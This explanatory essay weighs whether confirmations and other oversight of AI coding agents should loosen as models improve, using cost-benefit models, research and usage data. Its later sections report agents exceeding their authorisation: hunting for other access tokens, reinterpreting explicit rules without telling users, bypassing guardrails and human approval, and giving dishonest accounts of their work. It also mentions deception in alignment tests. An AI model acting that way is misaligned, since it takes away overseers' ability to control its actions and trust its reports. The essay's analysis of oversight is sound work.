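# Should oversight requirements loosen as AI agents become more capable?

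## What a confirmation does, and what loosening oversight can mean

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by using tools. It runs commands, sends messages or edits files, and uses each result to decide what to do next. Many agents stop at certain points and wait for a person to approve the next step. For example, a programmer might tell a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Local branches are on the programmer's own machine, and remote branches are on a server that the whole team shares. The agent lists the remote branches, writes a pattern that matches the ones that look old, and proposes a command that would delete every match. It then shows the programmer the command and waits for a yes or no.

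Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, keeps a log of its agents' missteps. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts a nearly identical case from that log. The engineers give three reasons to block the command: the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

The proposed command is a tool call. The AI model only produces text, and a surrounding program, the harness, turns that text into action. The harness can therefore hold a call until a person answers, which is called a confirmation, or permission prompt. A permission mode is the product setting that decides which actions run without a confirmation, and the permission default is the mode a user gets without choosing. In Claude Code's Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent reads files freely but asks before most edits, shell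 commands and network requests.

A sandbox, unlike a confirmation, is a technical boundary on the files, networks and systems an agent can reach, and it applies whether or not anyone is asked to approve an action. Everything the agent can reach inside that boundary determines the blast radius, which is the most damage the agent could do. If the programmer's credentials let the agent delete any branch on the shared server, the blast radius includes every branch on that server, even if the request was small.

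### Four jobs of a confirmation

The yes-or-no prompt does several jobs at once, and they come apart as agents get better.

The most obvious purpose of a confirmation is to catch the agent's errors. The pattern might match a branch that somebody updated yesterday, or the agent might mistake a colleague's branch for its own. Capability, meaning how difficult a task a model can complete, helps a good deal here. A stronger model can check when each branch last changed, who wrote it and whether its contents are already in the main version before it proposes anything.

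Human checking also helps catch errors, but it can miss many. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a legal study of why lawmakers put people inside automated decisions, describes MIDAS, a Michigan system that accused people of unemployment fraud. An audit found that 93% of its automated accusations were wrong. When a human reviewer took part, 44% were still wrong. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't reliably measure how much the reviewers helped.

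Even if every branch the agent matched is stale and nobody will miss any of them, the programmer still has not agreed to a mass deletion on a shared server. The second purpose of a confirmation is to obtain the user's authorisation. Anthropic's engineers built their automatic reviewer (a separate model that approves or blocks actions in the user's place) around this purpose, instructing it to check whether the user authorised an action. This is a stricter test than whether the action relates to the user's goal. Whatever the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

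An overeager action is a helpful step that goes beyond what the user authorised. Another case from the same log shows why greater competence doesn't prevent such actions. An agent hit a login error partway through a task and, instead of asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens. A better model would presumably find a working token faster, but its skill would not give it permission to use the token.

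A model that correctly predicts its user would approve an action does not yet have permission, just as someone who correctly guesses that a neighbour would lend them the car does not yet have permission to take it. Defenders of fewer prompts can point out that a good enough model will often predict correctly, and that people routinely accept this from human assistants for small, reversible steps. But some of the remote branches belong to colleagues, so even a perfect prediction of the programmer's wishes would leave out people with a stake in the decision.

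A confirmation can also supply a preference that the agent had no way to know, such as whether "old" means untouched for six months or already merged, or whether the team is keeping one stale branch because a customer still runs that version. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) distinguishes gaps that an agent can fill by research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. Capability helps an agent with the first kind and may help it recognise the second. In Anthropic's usage data, Claude checked in with users roughly twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupted it only slightly more often. A yes-or-no prompt is a poor way to learn a preference, because the agent can't tell from a refusal alone what the programmer meant by "old". An open question before the agent wrote its pattern would have worked better.

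The fourth job is to establish who is responsible. Once the programmer clicks yes, the deletion looks like the programmer's decision, and colleagues who lost work know whom to hold responsible. Several of the nine roles that Crootof and colleagues list for a human in the loop, including this one, have little to do with accuracy. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues argue that at least one person, company or other legal entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. A more capable agent may cause fewer such harms, but its capability doesn't determine who is accountable for them.

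Crootof and colleagues hold that responsibility can legitimately fall on the human in the loop if that person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. A programmer asked to approve a wildcard pattern on a busy afternoon, without seeing the names of the branches it matches, has the power to refuse and probably the judgment, but little information or time.

Elish (2019) named this worry in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation. One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so operators had to infer it from an auxiliary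 tank whose readings misled them. Early news coverage blamed the accident mainly on human error. The operators had made real mistakes, but plant managers and designers had shaped the conditions they worked in.

Elish notes limits to the concept. The article is about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, and not every automated system creates such a zone. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, press reports blamed the computer and the lawsuits went against the manufacturer. Still, the worry also applies to a prompt that shows a command without its consequences. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), a computational analysis of human-in-the-loop arrangements, finds that they can fail in ways the human cannot control, and urges lawmakers to avoid "scapegoating" the person involved. So a confirmation can appear to do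 the fourth job while doing it badly. If the programmer could not have known what the pattern matched, the click records little more than who approved the command.

### Forms of oversight, from before the task to after it

Oversight covers every arrangement by which people, or systems they set up, can notice, limit, stop or correct what an agent does. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use a narrower definition: mechanisms through which humans monitor, validate, intervene in or override automated behaviour. The wider one is useful because some of the strongest arrangements work with nobody present. In order of timing, they are:

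1. Limits that people set beforehand. The team could give the agent a credential that reads the shared server but cannot delete from it, and the command would then fail even if the programmer approved it. Shavit and colleagues also suggest a time limit, after which the agent halts until a human reviews and reauthorises it.
2. Approval of a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode the agent explores, writes a proposal and normally leaves the source code alone until the user accepts it. For the branches, the plan could be a list of names, and the programmer could strike out two of them. Anthropic describes this as moving oversight from the individual step to the overall strategy.
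3. Approval of each action, which is the permission prompt the programmer saw.
4. Live monitoring with the power to interrupt. A person or a second AI system watches the agent work and halts it when something looks wrong. The deletion itself may take a second, so a watcher would have to react earlier, when the agent started listing remote branches. Halting has costs of its own: Shavit and colleagues give the example of an agent that somebody stops when it has sent two of the invitations to a five-person meeting.
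5. Review afterwards, from a log of what the agent did. This is the lightest form, because it lets people see many actions without slowing any of them down.

The last form depends heavily on whether anyone can undo the action. Shavit and colleagues conclude that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. An edit to a file under version control meets that standard because the old text is still there, but a deleted remote branch meets it only if somebody kept a copy.

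These forms of oversight can partly substitute for one another, but one may not do everything another does. A credential without deletion rights prevents the agent from deleting branches on the server by mistake, but it doesn't establish which branches the programmer wanted deleted. Approving a plan can settle both what the agent is authorised to do and what the programmer wants, provided the agent then follows the plan.

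### Four things "loosen" can mean

A call to loosen oversight is ambiguous, and the readings differ enough that someone could accept one and reject another.

Loosening oversight can mean fewer prompts. Users notice this change, but on its own it is little evidence about safety. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that permission prompts fell by 84% when Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox that, among other limits, denied network access by default. The agent asked for permission less often, but it also had less access. In the branch case, a team that removed the agent's deletion rights could drop the deletion prompt and still have tighter control than before.

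Loosening oversight can mean replacing the human reviewer with a model. Under Claude Code's auto mode, the programmer would see no routine prompt, and a second model would judge the deletion instead. Anthropic has made this the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Whether oversight gets weaker depends on how good the new reviewer is compared with the old one. Anthropic's engineers called the change a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping all prompts, and "arguably a regression" for people who had been carefully approving every action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that a live service runs on.

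Loosening oversight can also mean giving an agent wider access. An agent that used to work on one project might get credentials for the whole company's code and still ask for confirmation as often as before, so counting prompts would not detect the change. Anthropic reports that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine.

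Loosening can also mean less total oversight, when a developer or user removes a check and puts nothing in its place. Whether a setting does this depends on where it is used. Claude Code has a mode that skips almost every prompt, and its documentation reserves that mode for isolated containers and virtual machines, where the agent can reach little of value. Used there, it mostly means fewer prompts. On a laptop whose credentials can delete the team's branches, with no automatic reviewer and nobody reading the log, it reduces total oversight. No agreed scale exists for adding up different kinds of oversight, but a rough test is to pick a harmful action and ask whether anyone, or anything they set up, could still prevent it, stop it or undo it.

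One view is that developers should require fewer confirmations as models improve, because a more competent model makes fewer mistakes, so each confirmation prevents less harm but takes the user just as much time. The other view is that more competent agents get larger tasks and wider access, so their failures are rarer but do more damage. On this view, competence also leaves people less able to step in when it matters, as Mitchell and colleagues argue.

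## The case for fewer confirmations from more competent models

The case for asking less often is a cost-benefit argument about individual prompts. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Better models propose fewer harmful actions.
2. Each prompt has a cost, mainly in the user's time and attention.
3. A prompt is worth having only if the harm it prevents exceeds that cost.
4. So the number of worthwhile prompts falls as models improve.

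*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a related recommendation called "graduated autonomy", in which developers relax approval requirements for an agent that has demonstrated reliability, using data on its performance to decide when. This is more cautious than the argument above, whose first premise is that good conduct can be inferred from capability alone.

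### What one prompt is worth

The third premise translates into a formula:

net value of a prompt = p × d × H − c

Here p is the chance that the proposed action is harmful, d is the detection rate (the share of harmful proposed actions that the reviewer refuses), H is the harm a refusal avoids, and c is the burden of asking.

Suppose a coding agent proposes one harmful command in every 1,000, the user refuses half of the harmful ones, and each one that gets through costs $500 to repair. Suppose also that each confirmation prompt takes about twelve seconds of the user's time, which costs 20 cents if the user earns $60 an hour. On average, each prompt prevents 0.001 × 0.5 × $500, or 25 cents, of harm, so its net benefit is 5 cents.

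If the model instead proposes a harmful command once in every 10,000 and nothing else changes, the prompt prevents 2.5 cents of harm but still costs 20 cents, a net loss of 17.5 cents. The prompt breaks even when the rate of harmful commands is p = c / (d × H), which is 1 in 1,250 with these numbers.

The result of the calculation depends on the action. If a mass deletion on a shared server would cost $20,000 to repair, a prompt before it is still worth 80 cents with the better model. So the argument supports dropping prompts for routine commands first, and it may never justify dropping them for the most damaging ones.

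The premises also don't establish the conclusion. They concern the value of a prompt for a given action, but the number of worthwhile prompts also depends on how many actions the agent takes. Suppose 50 actions in a 1,000-action project justify a prompt, and a better model reduces this to 5. If the user then gives the agent a 10,000-action project, 50 actions will again justify a prompt at the new rate.

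The example also changes only p, but H may grow as people give better agents wider access, and d may fall as people pay less attention. A detection rate of one half may already be too high, since Anthropic found that paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, even the first prompt in the example loses money. This strengthens the case against that prompt, but it isn't evidence that the action is safe.

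The effect of confirmation prompts on productivity is hard to measure. Anthropic reports that people on its Team and Enterprise plans who use auto mode, where an automatic reviewer replaces most prompts, ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). The most productive programmers may have adopted auto mode first, so having fewer prompts probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

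The value of c can also change. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) is a mathematical analysis of agents that can either search for an answer themselves or ask a person. Giving such an agent more useful independent work raised the optimal expected number of human answers in at least 88% of the settings where the agent could repeat its search, probably because waiting for a reply wastes less time when the agent has something else to do. In some settings, letting the agent withdraw a question also raised the number of answers, while lowering total cost. In the example above, the prompt for the better model would break even at 2.5 cents, or about a second and a half of the user's time. That is too little time to read a command carefully, but an agent that collected its questions and kept working might bring the cost of each prompt closer to that figure.

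*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar formula for the best share of actions to leave unreviewed. The share depends on how the expected harm from one unreviewed action compares with the cost of a review. When the harm is about a third of the review cost, the best share is 78%. When the harm is 80% of the review cost, the share drops to 8%, and when it exceeds the review cost, a person should review everything. The harm also grows with the unreviewed share, because errors spread through unchecked actions.

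In the worked example, the expected harm from an unreviewed action falls from 50 cents to 5 cents, while a review costs 20 cents. Under this second formula, a user whose model improved tenfold would go from reviewing every action to reviewing fewer than a quarter of them.

### From calendar software to current agents

This reasoning is older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read an incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and draft an appointment. Horvitz gave each option one value if the user wanted the service and another if they didn't. LookOut weighted these values by their probabilities and chose the option with the highest expected value.

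This gives two thresholds. Suppose, using made-up values between 0 and 1, that when the user wants an appointment, acting is worth 1, asking 0.8 and doing nothing 0.2. When the user doesn't want one, acting is worth 0, asking 0.6 and doing nothing 1. The best policy is then to do nothing when the probability that the user wants an appointment is below 40%, ask when it is between 40% and 75%, and act when it is above 75%. A program that reads emails better will produce more estimates near 0% or 100%, so fewer emails will fall in the middle range where asking is best.

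The thresholds also depend on the stakes. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in other work, so the program needs a higher probability that the action is wanted before it acts. Better guessing and more harmful mistakes therefore have opposite effects on whether the program should ask first, as p and H do in the formula.

*CASEL* (2026), a method for agents that carry out long tasks, multiplies the chance that an action is wrong by the consequence if it is. The controller can then let the action run, verify it, try it in a sandbox, ask a clarifying question, seek approval or decline to act. The controller has to estimate both the chance and the consequence, because nobody can observe either while the agent is working. An agent that underestimates how likely it is to be wrong would skip approvals in the cases where it most needs them.

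*Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that offer help unprompted, also compares acting, asking and staying silent by expected value, but it adds the constraint that an agent that doesn't know whether it is authorised to act on outside systems may ask for authorisation but may not act. The constraint matters because the formula accounts only for catching errors, not for authorisation. One could include authorisation in p by counting every unauthorised action as harmful, but then a model that makes fewer technical mistakes would not necessarily have a lower p.

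### Where to put the checks in a long task

The formula also treats actions as independent, but in a long task they depend on one another. A wrong date early in a travel booking can spoil everything the agent books afterwards. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) works out where to place confirmations when errors carry forward.

They began by watching eight people supervise existing agents on five tasks, such as planning a trip and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Checking every step was unattractive too, and one participant commented, "I'd rather do it myself." When something went wrong, people mostly followed the same sequence:

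1. Confirm: the user compares the current result with what they wanted.
2. Diagnose: if it looks wrong, the user goes through the agent's steps in order until they find the first mistake.
3. Correct: the user tells the agent how to fix that step.
4. Redo: the agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

Zhou and colleagues modeled this sequence as a scheduling problem in which the goal is to finish the task correctly in the least time. Each step has its own probability of success. Once the agent makes a mistake, every later state counts as wrong until the user finds and fixes the mistake.

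For each possible gap between two checks, the model calculates the total expected time. The user always spends time on the confirmation at the end of the gap. If the work is correct, the agent continues. If it isn't, the user has to diagnose and correct the error, and the agent has to redo the steps. The model calculates this extra time for each step where the first mistake could occur and weights it by the chance that it occurs there. Longer gaps mean fewer confirmations but leave more steps to search and repeat when something fails.

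An algorithm finds the best schedule by working backwards from the last step, where there is always a check. For every earlier step, it records which next check gives the lowest expected time. One of the paper's examples has five steps with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and each confirmation, inspection or repeated step takes one unit of time. Once the user has verified step 1, the best schedule has checks after steps 2, 3 and 5, so the last two steps, which are more reliable than the first two, share a check.

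As an agent's accuracy per step rises, the best schedule has fewer checks. Zhou and colleagues varied that accuracy from 60% to 99% for a 16-step image-editing task. At 70% or below, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step. Above 80%, the number of checks fell quickly, and at 99% only the final check remained. When they put a group of unreliable steps in the middle of a task, the checks clustered there. Checks were also further apart when diagnosing an error or redoing the work took less time, so a faster agent would get fewer checks even if it were no more accurate.

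If each of 16 steps succeeds 99% of the time, about 15% of runs still contain a mistake (1 − 0.99¹⁶). That rate is acceptable under the model's time-saving objective because repairing an occasional failure at the end takes less time than interrupting every run.

To test the schedules, Zhou and colleagues recruited 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised a simulated agent in three settings: online shopping, image editing and the cooking game Overcooked. In each setting they did one task with the model's intermediate checks and one with a single check at the end. Thirty-nine of the 48, or 81%, preferred the intermediate checks. With those checks, average completion time fell by 13.54%, from about 265 to 229 seconds.

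Most of the gain from intermediate checks came from catching early errors. The checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when it went wrong late.

The experiment can be awkward evidence for fewer confirmations, because the condition with more of them did better. The baseline was one check at the end, which was common among the agents the researchers reviewed. Every task in the main comparison also contained an error. This was reasonable at the accuracies in the study, where an agent would finish only about a third of its tasks without a mistake, but with a more reliable agent many of the checks would find nothing. In the simulations, the best number of checks falls as accuracy rises, which supports the general argument.

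Those accuracies are now out of date. Zhou and colleagues treated a success rate of roughly 30% on multi-step tasks as typical, citing tests of models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. By early 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that would each take a person nearly five hours, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. With higher accuracies, the same algorithm would recommend fewer checks than the 48 participants saw.

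A more serious limit is that the model accounts only for time. Its fourth stage, redo, assumes the agent can repeat the step, but an agent can't unsend an email. Zhou and colleagues leave irreversible harm to future work and suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. The model also assumes the user recognises an error at each check, but participants in the researchers' preliminary study missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

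### When deferring to people costs value

Besides taking time, a confirmation can lead to a worse outcome if the person gives the wrong answer. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) makes this argument formally. In its model, a person orders a robot, meaning any autonomous system, to take an action, and the robot chooses whether to comply. They share the goal of getting the best outcome for the person. The person knows what they value but sometimes gives a poor order, and the robot has to infer those values from the orders.

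Milli and colleagues define the robot's "autonomy advantage" as the expected extra value of what the robot does over what the person ordered. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. They prove that a robot which infers the person's values as well as the evidence allows, and picks the best action, never has a negative advantage on average. This is because following the order is one of the robot's options, so it departs from the order only when it expects something better. They also prove that always obeying is the best policy only if the person never gives a suboptimal order.

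The theorems are about orders rather than permission prompts, but refusing a prompt is an order not to act. They imply that an agent that always defers to its user gives up whatever it could have gained by overruling the user's mistakes. The potential gain is larger with people who make more mistakes, but it takes longer to arrive because their orders are weaker evidence of what they want.

The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of what people can care about. When Milli and colleagues removed some features the person cared about from a simulated robot's model, the robot disobeyed more often than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeyed. With irrelevant features added instead, the robot obeyed more often than necessary but still outperformed an always-obedient one in the long run.

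In the branch clean-up, suppose the agent judges branches by their age and whether the team has merged them, but lacks a feature for whether a customer might still run an old version. If the programmer tells it to keep such a branch, the agent may treat the instruction as a mistake. More evidence about age and merging won't correct this. A large language model presumably represents many more human concerns than a simulation with ten features, which favours loosening oversight, but nobody can list the concerns it lacks.

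Milli and colleagues propose a partial safeguard. The robot obeys for an initial period and records how often it would have followed the person's first order based on its own inference. If that rate is too low, the robot is probably missing something and should keep obeying. They conclude that systems should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

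Human error can also be a reason for an AI system to ask for more confirmations. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) studies an AI system whose goal is to preserve people's ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The system sometimes asks a person to confirm a direct order, because the order may be a mistake and an irreversible action would leave the person unable to change their mind. In one worked example, where the person makes a mistake 10% of the time, the best policy is to act after the order and one confirmation. As the mistake rate rises, the best number of confirmations can first grow and then shrink, since an error-prone person may also fail to confirm a correct order. Because these mistakes are the person's, a more competent AI system would not by itself make the confirmation unnecessary.

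In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) model an agent that chooses at each step whether to act or ask, while a person chooses whether to trust or oversee. They prove that if the agent gains by acting alone more often, the person does not end up worse off. This result requires that the incentives of the agent and the person be tied together in a particular way, and that asking be a burden to the agent. They treat these conditions as design requirements, which developers have to meet by setting the right costs and penalties.

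A test of the idea used two language models, one playing the human, on tasks with risks such as giving the wrong guests access to a smart lock. After training, the pair committed fewer safety violations, and the agent tended to ask at risky points and act alone elsewhere. The person in this game can't override an agent that chooses not to ask, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask, which comes from the incentives rather than from greater capability.

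### What users do as they gain experience

Usage data gives a partial test of the argument. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions, and on a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, where they could see a wider range of uses but only one call at a time. For privacy reasons, a Claude model did most of the classifying, including the judgments of risk, complexity and human involvement.

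Experienced Claude Code users required manual approval less often and interrupted the agent more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is the work the agent does between starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a shift, as users gain experience, from checking each step beforehand to watching the agent and stepping in.

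That reading is plausible, and if it is right, people were still overseeing the agent despite seeing fewer prompts. Other explanations also fit the data. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some users may only have been changing a setting they had never wanted. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start.

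At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on internal users' hardest tasks doubled. The first and last steps of the argument predict this pattern, but the figures don't show which change caused the other, because the models, the product and the staff's skill at using it were all changing. Interventions also include more than refused prompts, and the success rate measures whether the agent completed the task, which it could do while overstepping its instructions.

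On the public interface, people took part in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. If people chose their checks by expected harm, one might expect more involvement in complex tasks, which offer more ways to go wrong. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. If the first explanation is right, oversight can decrease because it is inconvenient, whether or not the agent has become safer. Both percentages are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes detected a human where there was none.

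The researchers' boldest claim is that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. They point to the drop in interventions and to Claude Code's longest turns. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile turn (longer than all but one in a thousand) nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. They also cite METR's estimate of nearly five hours, but warn that it is not directly comparable because it measures how long a person would need for the task, and the agent may finish much faster.

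The METR figure is also a weak basis for removing checks, because it describes tasks that the model fails half the time. Failures in METR's idealised tests have no real-world consequences, but whether a model can handle more autonomy depends on both how often it fails and what happens when it does.

Turns lengthened smoothly across Anthropic's model releases. If better models were the main reason, turn length should have jumped with each release, so capability alone does not explain the trend. Anthropic draws the same conclusion and suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled, which suggests that the trend depends partly on who is using the agent. People gave agents more autonomy during these months, but the data can't show that they did so because harmful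 actions had become rarer.

The strongest evidence for fewer prompts may be that only 0.8% of tool calls on the public interface appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A product that asked only before those actions would stop about once in 125 calls, but it would have to recognise them in advance, and any it missed would go ahead without a prompt. In the sample of just under a million calls, 0.8% is roughly 8,000 irreversible actions. Nearly half of the sample was software engineering, where people can often test work and undo it, so the share could be quite different in finance or medicine.

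## How capability changes the chance and the size of harm

The risk from an AI agent depends on how often it fails and how much damage each failure does. The case for fewer confirmations starts from the premise that better models propose fewer harmful actions, but even if true, this addresses only how often agents fail. In May 2026, Anthropic's engineers wrote in *How we contain Claude across products* that training and safeguards had steadily made failures less likely, while the damage a failure could do "only grows as capabilities and access expand".

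### Capability, reliability and staying within bounds

A "better" model can be more capable, more reliable or more likely to stay within what the user authorised. Reliability is how consistently it succeeds at tasks of a given difficulty. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 fails half of its five-hour tasks, which would make it capable but unreliable at that level.

In the branch clean-up, a capable agent can work out which branches the team has already merged, and a reliable one gets this right in the hundredth repository as well as the first. An agent that stays within its authorisation deletes nothing on the shared server until the programmer agrees. A test that checks only whether the agent finished the job can miss a breach of authorisation, because an agent that used somebody else's access token to finish would still pass.

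Training for capability can make an agent worse at staying within bounds. Developers train agents partly by rewarding them for completing tasks in practice environments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's tests of the model, describes how some of these environments accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials. Similar behaviour then appeared in environments outside the training set. Anthropic removed the faulty environments from later training runs.

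Better understanding doesn't reliably prevent these failures either, because some of them aren't misunderstandings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a near-final version of the model that fetched a web page by a method its instructions ruled out. In its written reasoning, the model first called the instructions "unambiguous", then argued that this reading made the rule "absurd", and finally settled on a narrower reading that allowed the fetch. It didn't tell the user. A weaker model might have broken the same rule by overlooking it.

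Claude Mythos 5 did something similar, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. A user asked it to publish one document, and an automatic check stopped it from overwriting another. The model reasoned that the request had also covered the second document, only "less explicitly", although the user had given no permission for that one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that patterns in the model's internal activity associated with rule-breaking and concealment regularly appeared during unwanted actions, even when its written reasoning showed no clear sign of either. If that interpretation is right, the model had the information it needed to stop, and greater capability alone would not have made it stop.

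### From one Claude model to the next

The system cards allow a rough check of whether harmful actions have become rarer. The comparison starts with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model in early 2026. Mythos Preview followed in April, but Anthropic gave it only to a limited set of partners because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Anthropic built a test for Mythos Preview in which the agent is partway through a task on a simulated live system, under time pressure and with nobody to ask. The agent can hardly finish the task without side effects. Mythos Preview took a destructive action 0.3% of the time. It gave up too easily in another 0.5% of cases, which also counts as a failure, so a model can't do well by doing nothing. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and an early version of Mythos Preview all did worse on both measures.

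A second test used real internal Claude Code sessions in which a model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or killing jobs. Researchers cut each session off just before the destructive action and had Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each choose the next action. Mythos Preview chose a destructive action less often, although the size of the gap depended heavily on which model had produced the original session.

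So far this supports the premise, since the more capable model behaved better. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, complicates that conclusion. It was less capable overall than Mythos Preview but more capable than the previous Opus model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports significantly fewer reckless and destructive actions than in the previous two Opus releases.

Mythos 5 followed in June and was the most capable model Anthropic had trained at that point. For its card, researchers repeated the test with real sessions and let each model continue for up to eight actions. Mythos 5 was about as likely as Mythos Preview to act destructively, but its destructive actions tended to have a larger impact, such as changing a shared database where Mythos Preview might have changed local code. Opus 4.8, the least capable of the three models compared, behaved best. Mythos 5 was more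 likely than Opus 4.8 to act destructively, to bypass safety guardrails and to go beyond the request, which Anthropic called an "apparent regression".

The table puts these results beside those for the two models that followed.

| Model and date of card | Destructive or reckless actions | Keeping to stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Fewer than Opus 4.6 | Earlier versions sometimes worked around blocks; Anthropic saw no such severe cases in the final version |
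| Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Well below Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | Works around restrictions less often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, except limits on network access |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | About as many as Mythos Preview, more than Opus 4.8, and with larger impact | Bypasses guardrails more often than Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Reckless behaviour significantly down | On a par with Opus 4.8 at respecting explicit constraints, and slightly worse than Mythos 5 |
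| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Misbehaviour overall slightly worse than Opus 5, better than Mythos 5 | Ignores explicit constraints less than earlier models, but slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass human approval |

The last two columns don't change together, and results also differ between tests, so a single safety score would hide these differences. Opus 5 was less reckless than its predecessors but no better at respecting explicit constraints, while Mythos 5.1 got better at respecting constraints but slightly worse overall. Mythos 5 bypassed guardrails more often than Opus 4.8 in the continued coding sessions, but it seems to have ignored explicit constraints slightly less often in a broader set of simulated scenarios.

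The percentages also don't show a trend, because they are shares of different things. The 0.3% for Mythos Preview is a share of simulated scenarios that researchers designed to tempt the model. For Mythos 5, Anthropic says it flagged 1–2% of coding sessions as destructive. Its monitoring of internal use found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single stretches of model output). Even with a rate that low, a company whose agents produced a million completions a day could see up to 100 such attempts daily.

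Together, the cards support a weak version of the premise. Harmful actions have become rarer since Opus 4.6, but an individual upgrade can make them more common. A company that dropped some confirmations with each more capable model would have dropped some when it moved from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, even though the results were a reason to keep them.

OpenAI had a similar experience in September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

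Without published rates, nobody outside OpenAI can say how much worse GPT-6.1 Astra was. The decision can also support the other side, because if developers hold back models that misbehave, the premise may hold better for released models than for models in general. But the safety would then come from the developer's screening, so a user who wants fewer prompts would have to trust the developer's tests and standards as well as the model.

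### How the best-behaved model can carry the most risk

When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, it said the model was the best-aligned it had released, by a significant margin and on essentially every dimension it could measure. It also said the model probably posed "the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released. Anthropic gives three reasons why both claims can be true, though they seem to conflict.

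A more capable model does more harm when it goes wrong, whether it has a bad motive or has badly misunderstood a request. When a researcher asked an earlier version of Mythos Preview to stop one evaluation on a shared server, it stopped every user's similar evaluations, despite specific warnings to be careful. Any agent with the necessary access could have made that mistake.

In other cases, greater skill makes an attempt at harm more likely to succeed. Given a set of known crashes in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so very reliably. A weak model often fails when it tries to do something it shouldn't, and a strong model loses this unplanned safeguard. If the strong model tries half as often as the weak one but is ten times as likely to succeed on each attempt, it does the unwanted thing five times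 as often.

Anthropic also says that capable models often use complex tools in ways the average user finds less intuitive, which makes casual oversight harder. Its engineers noticed the same problem in Claude Code, where agents write increasingly ambitious commands and users find it harder to see when an agent has gone off course. Pilot users of Mythos 5 complained about dense writing and said the model explained less of its work unprompted.

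The evidence is mixed, though. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 gave dishonest reports on its own coding work about five times less often than Mythos Preview and nearly 17 times less often than Sonnet 4.6. An agent that describes its work honestly is easier to oversee, even if its commands are hard to read. So agents don't necessarily become harder to oversee as they become more capable, and developers can partly counter that tendency through training.

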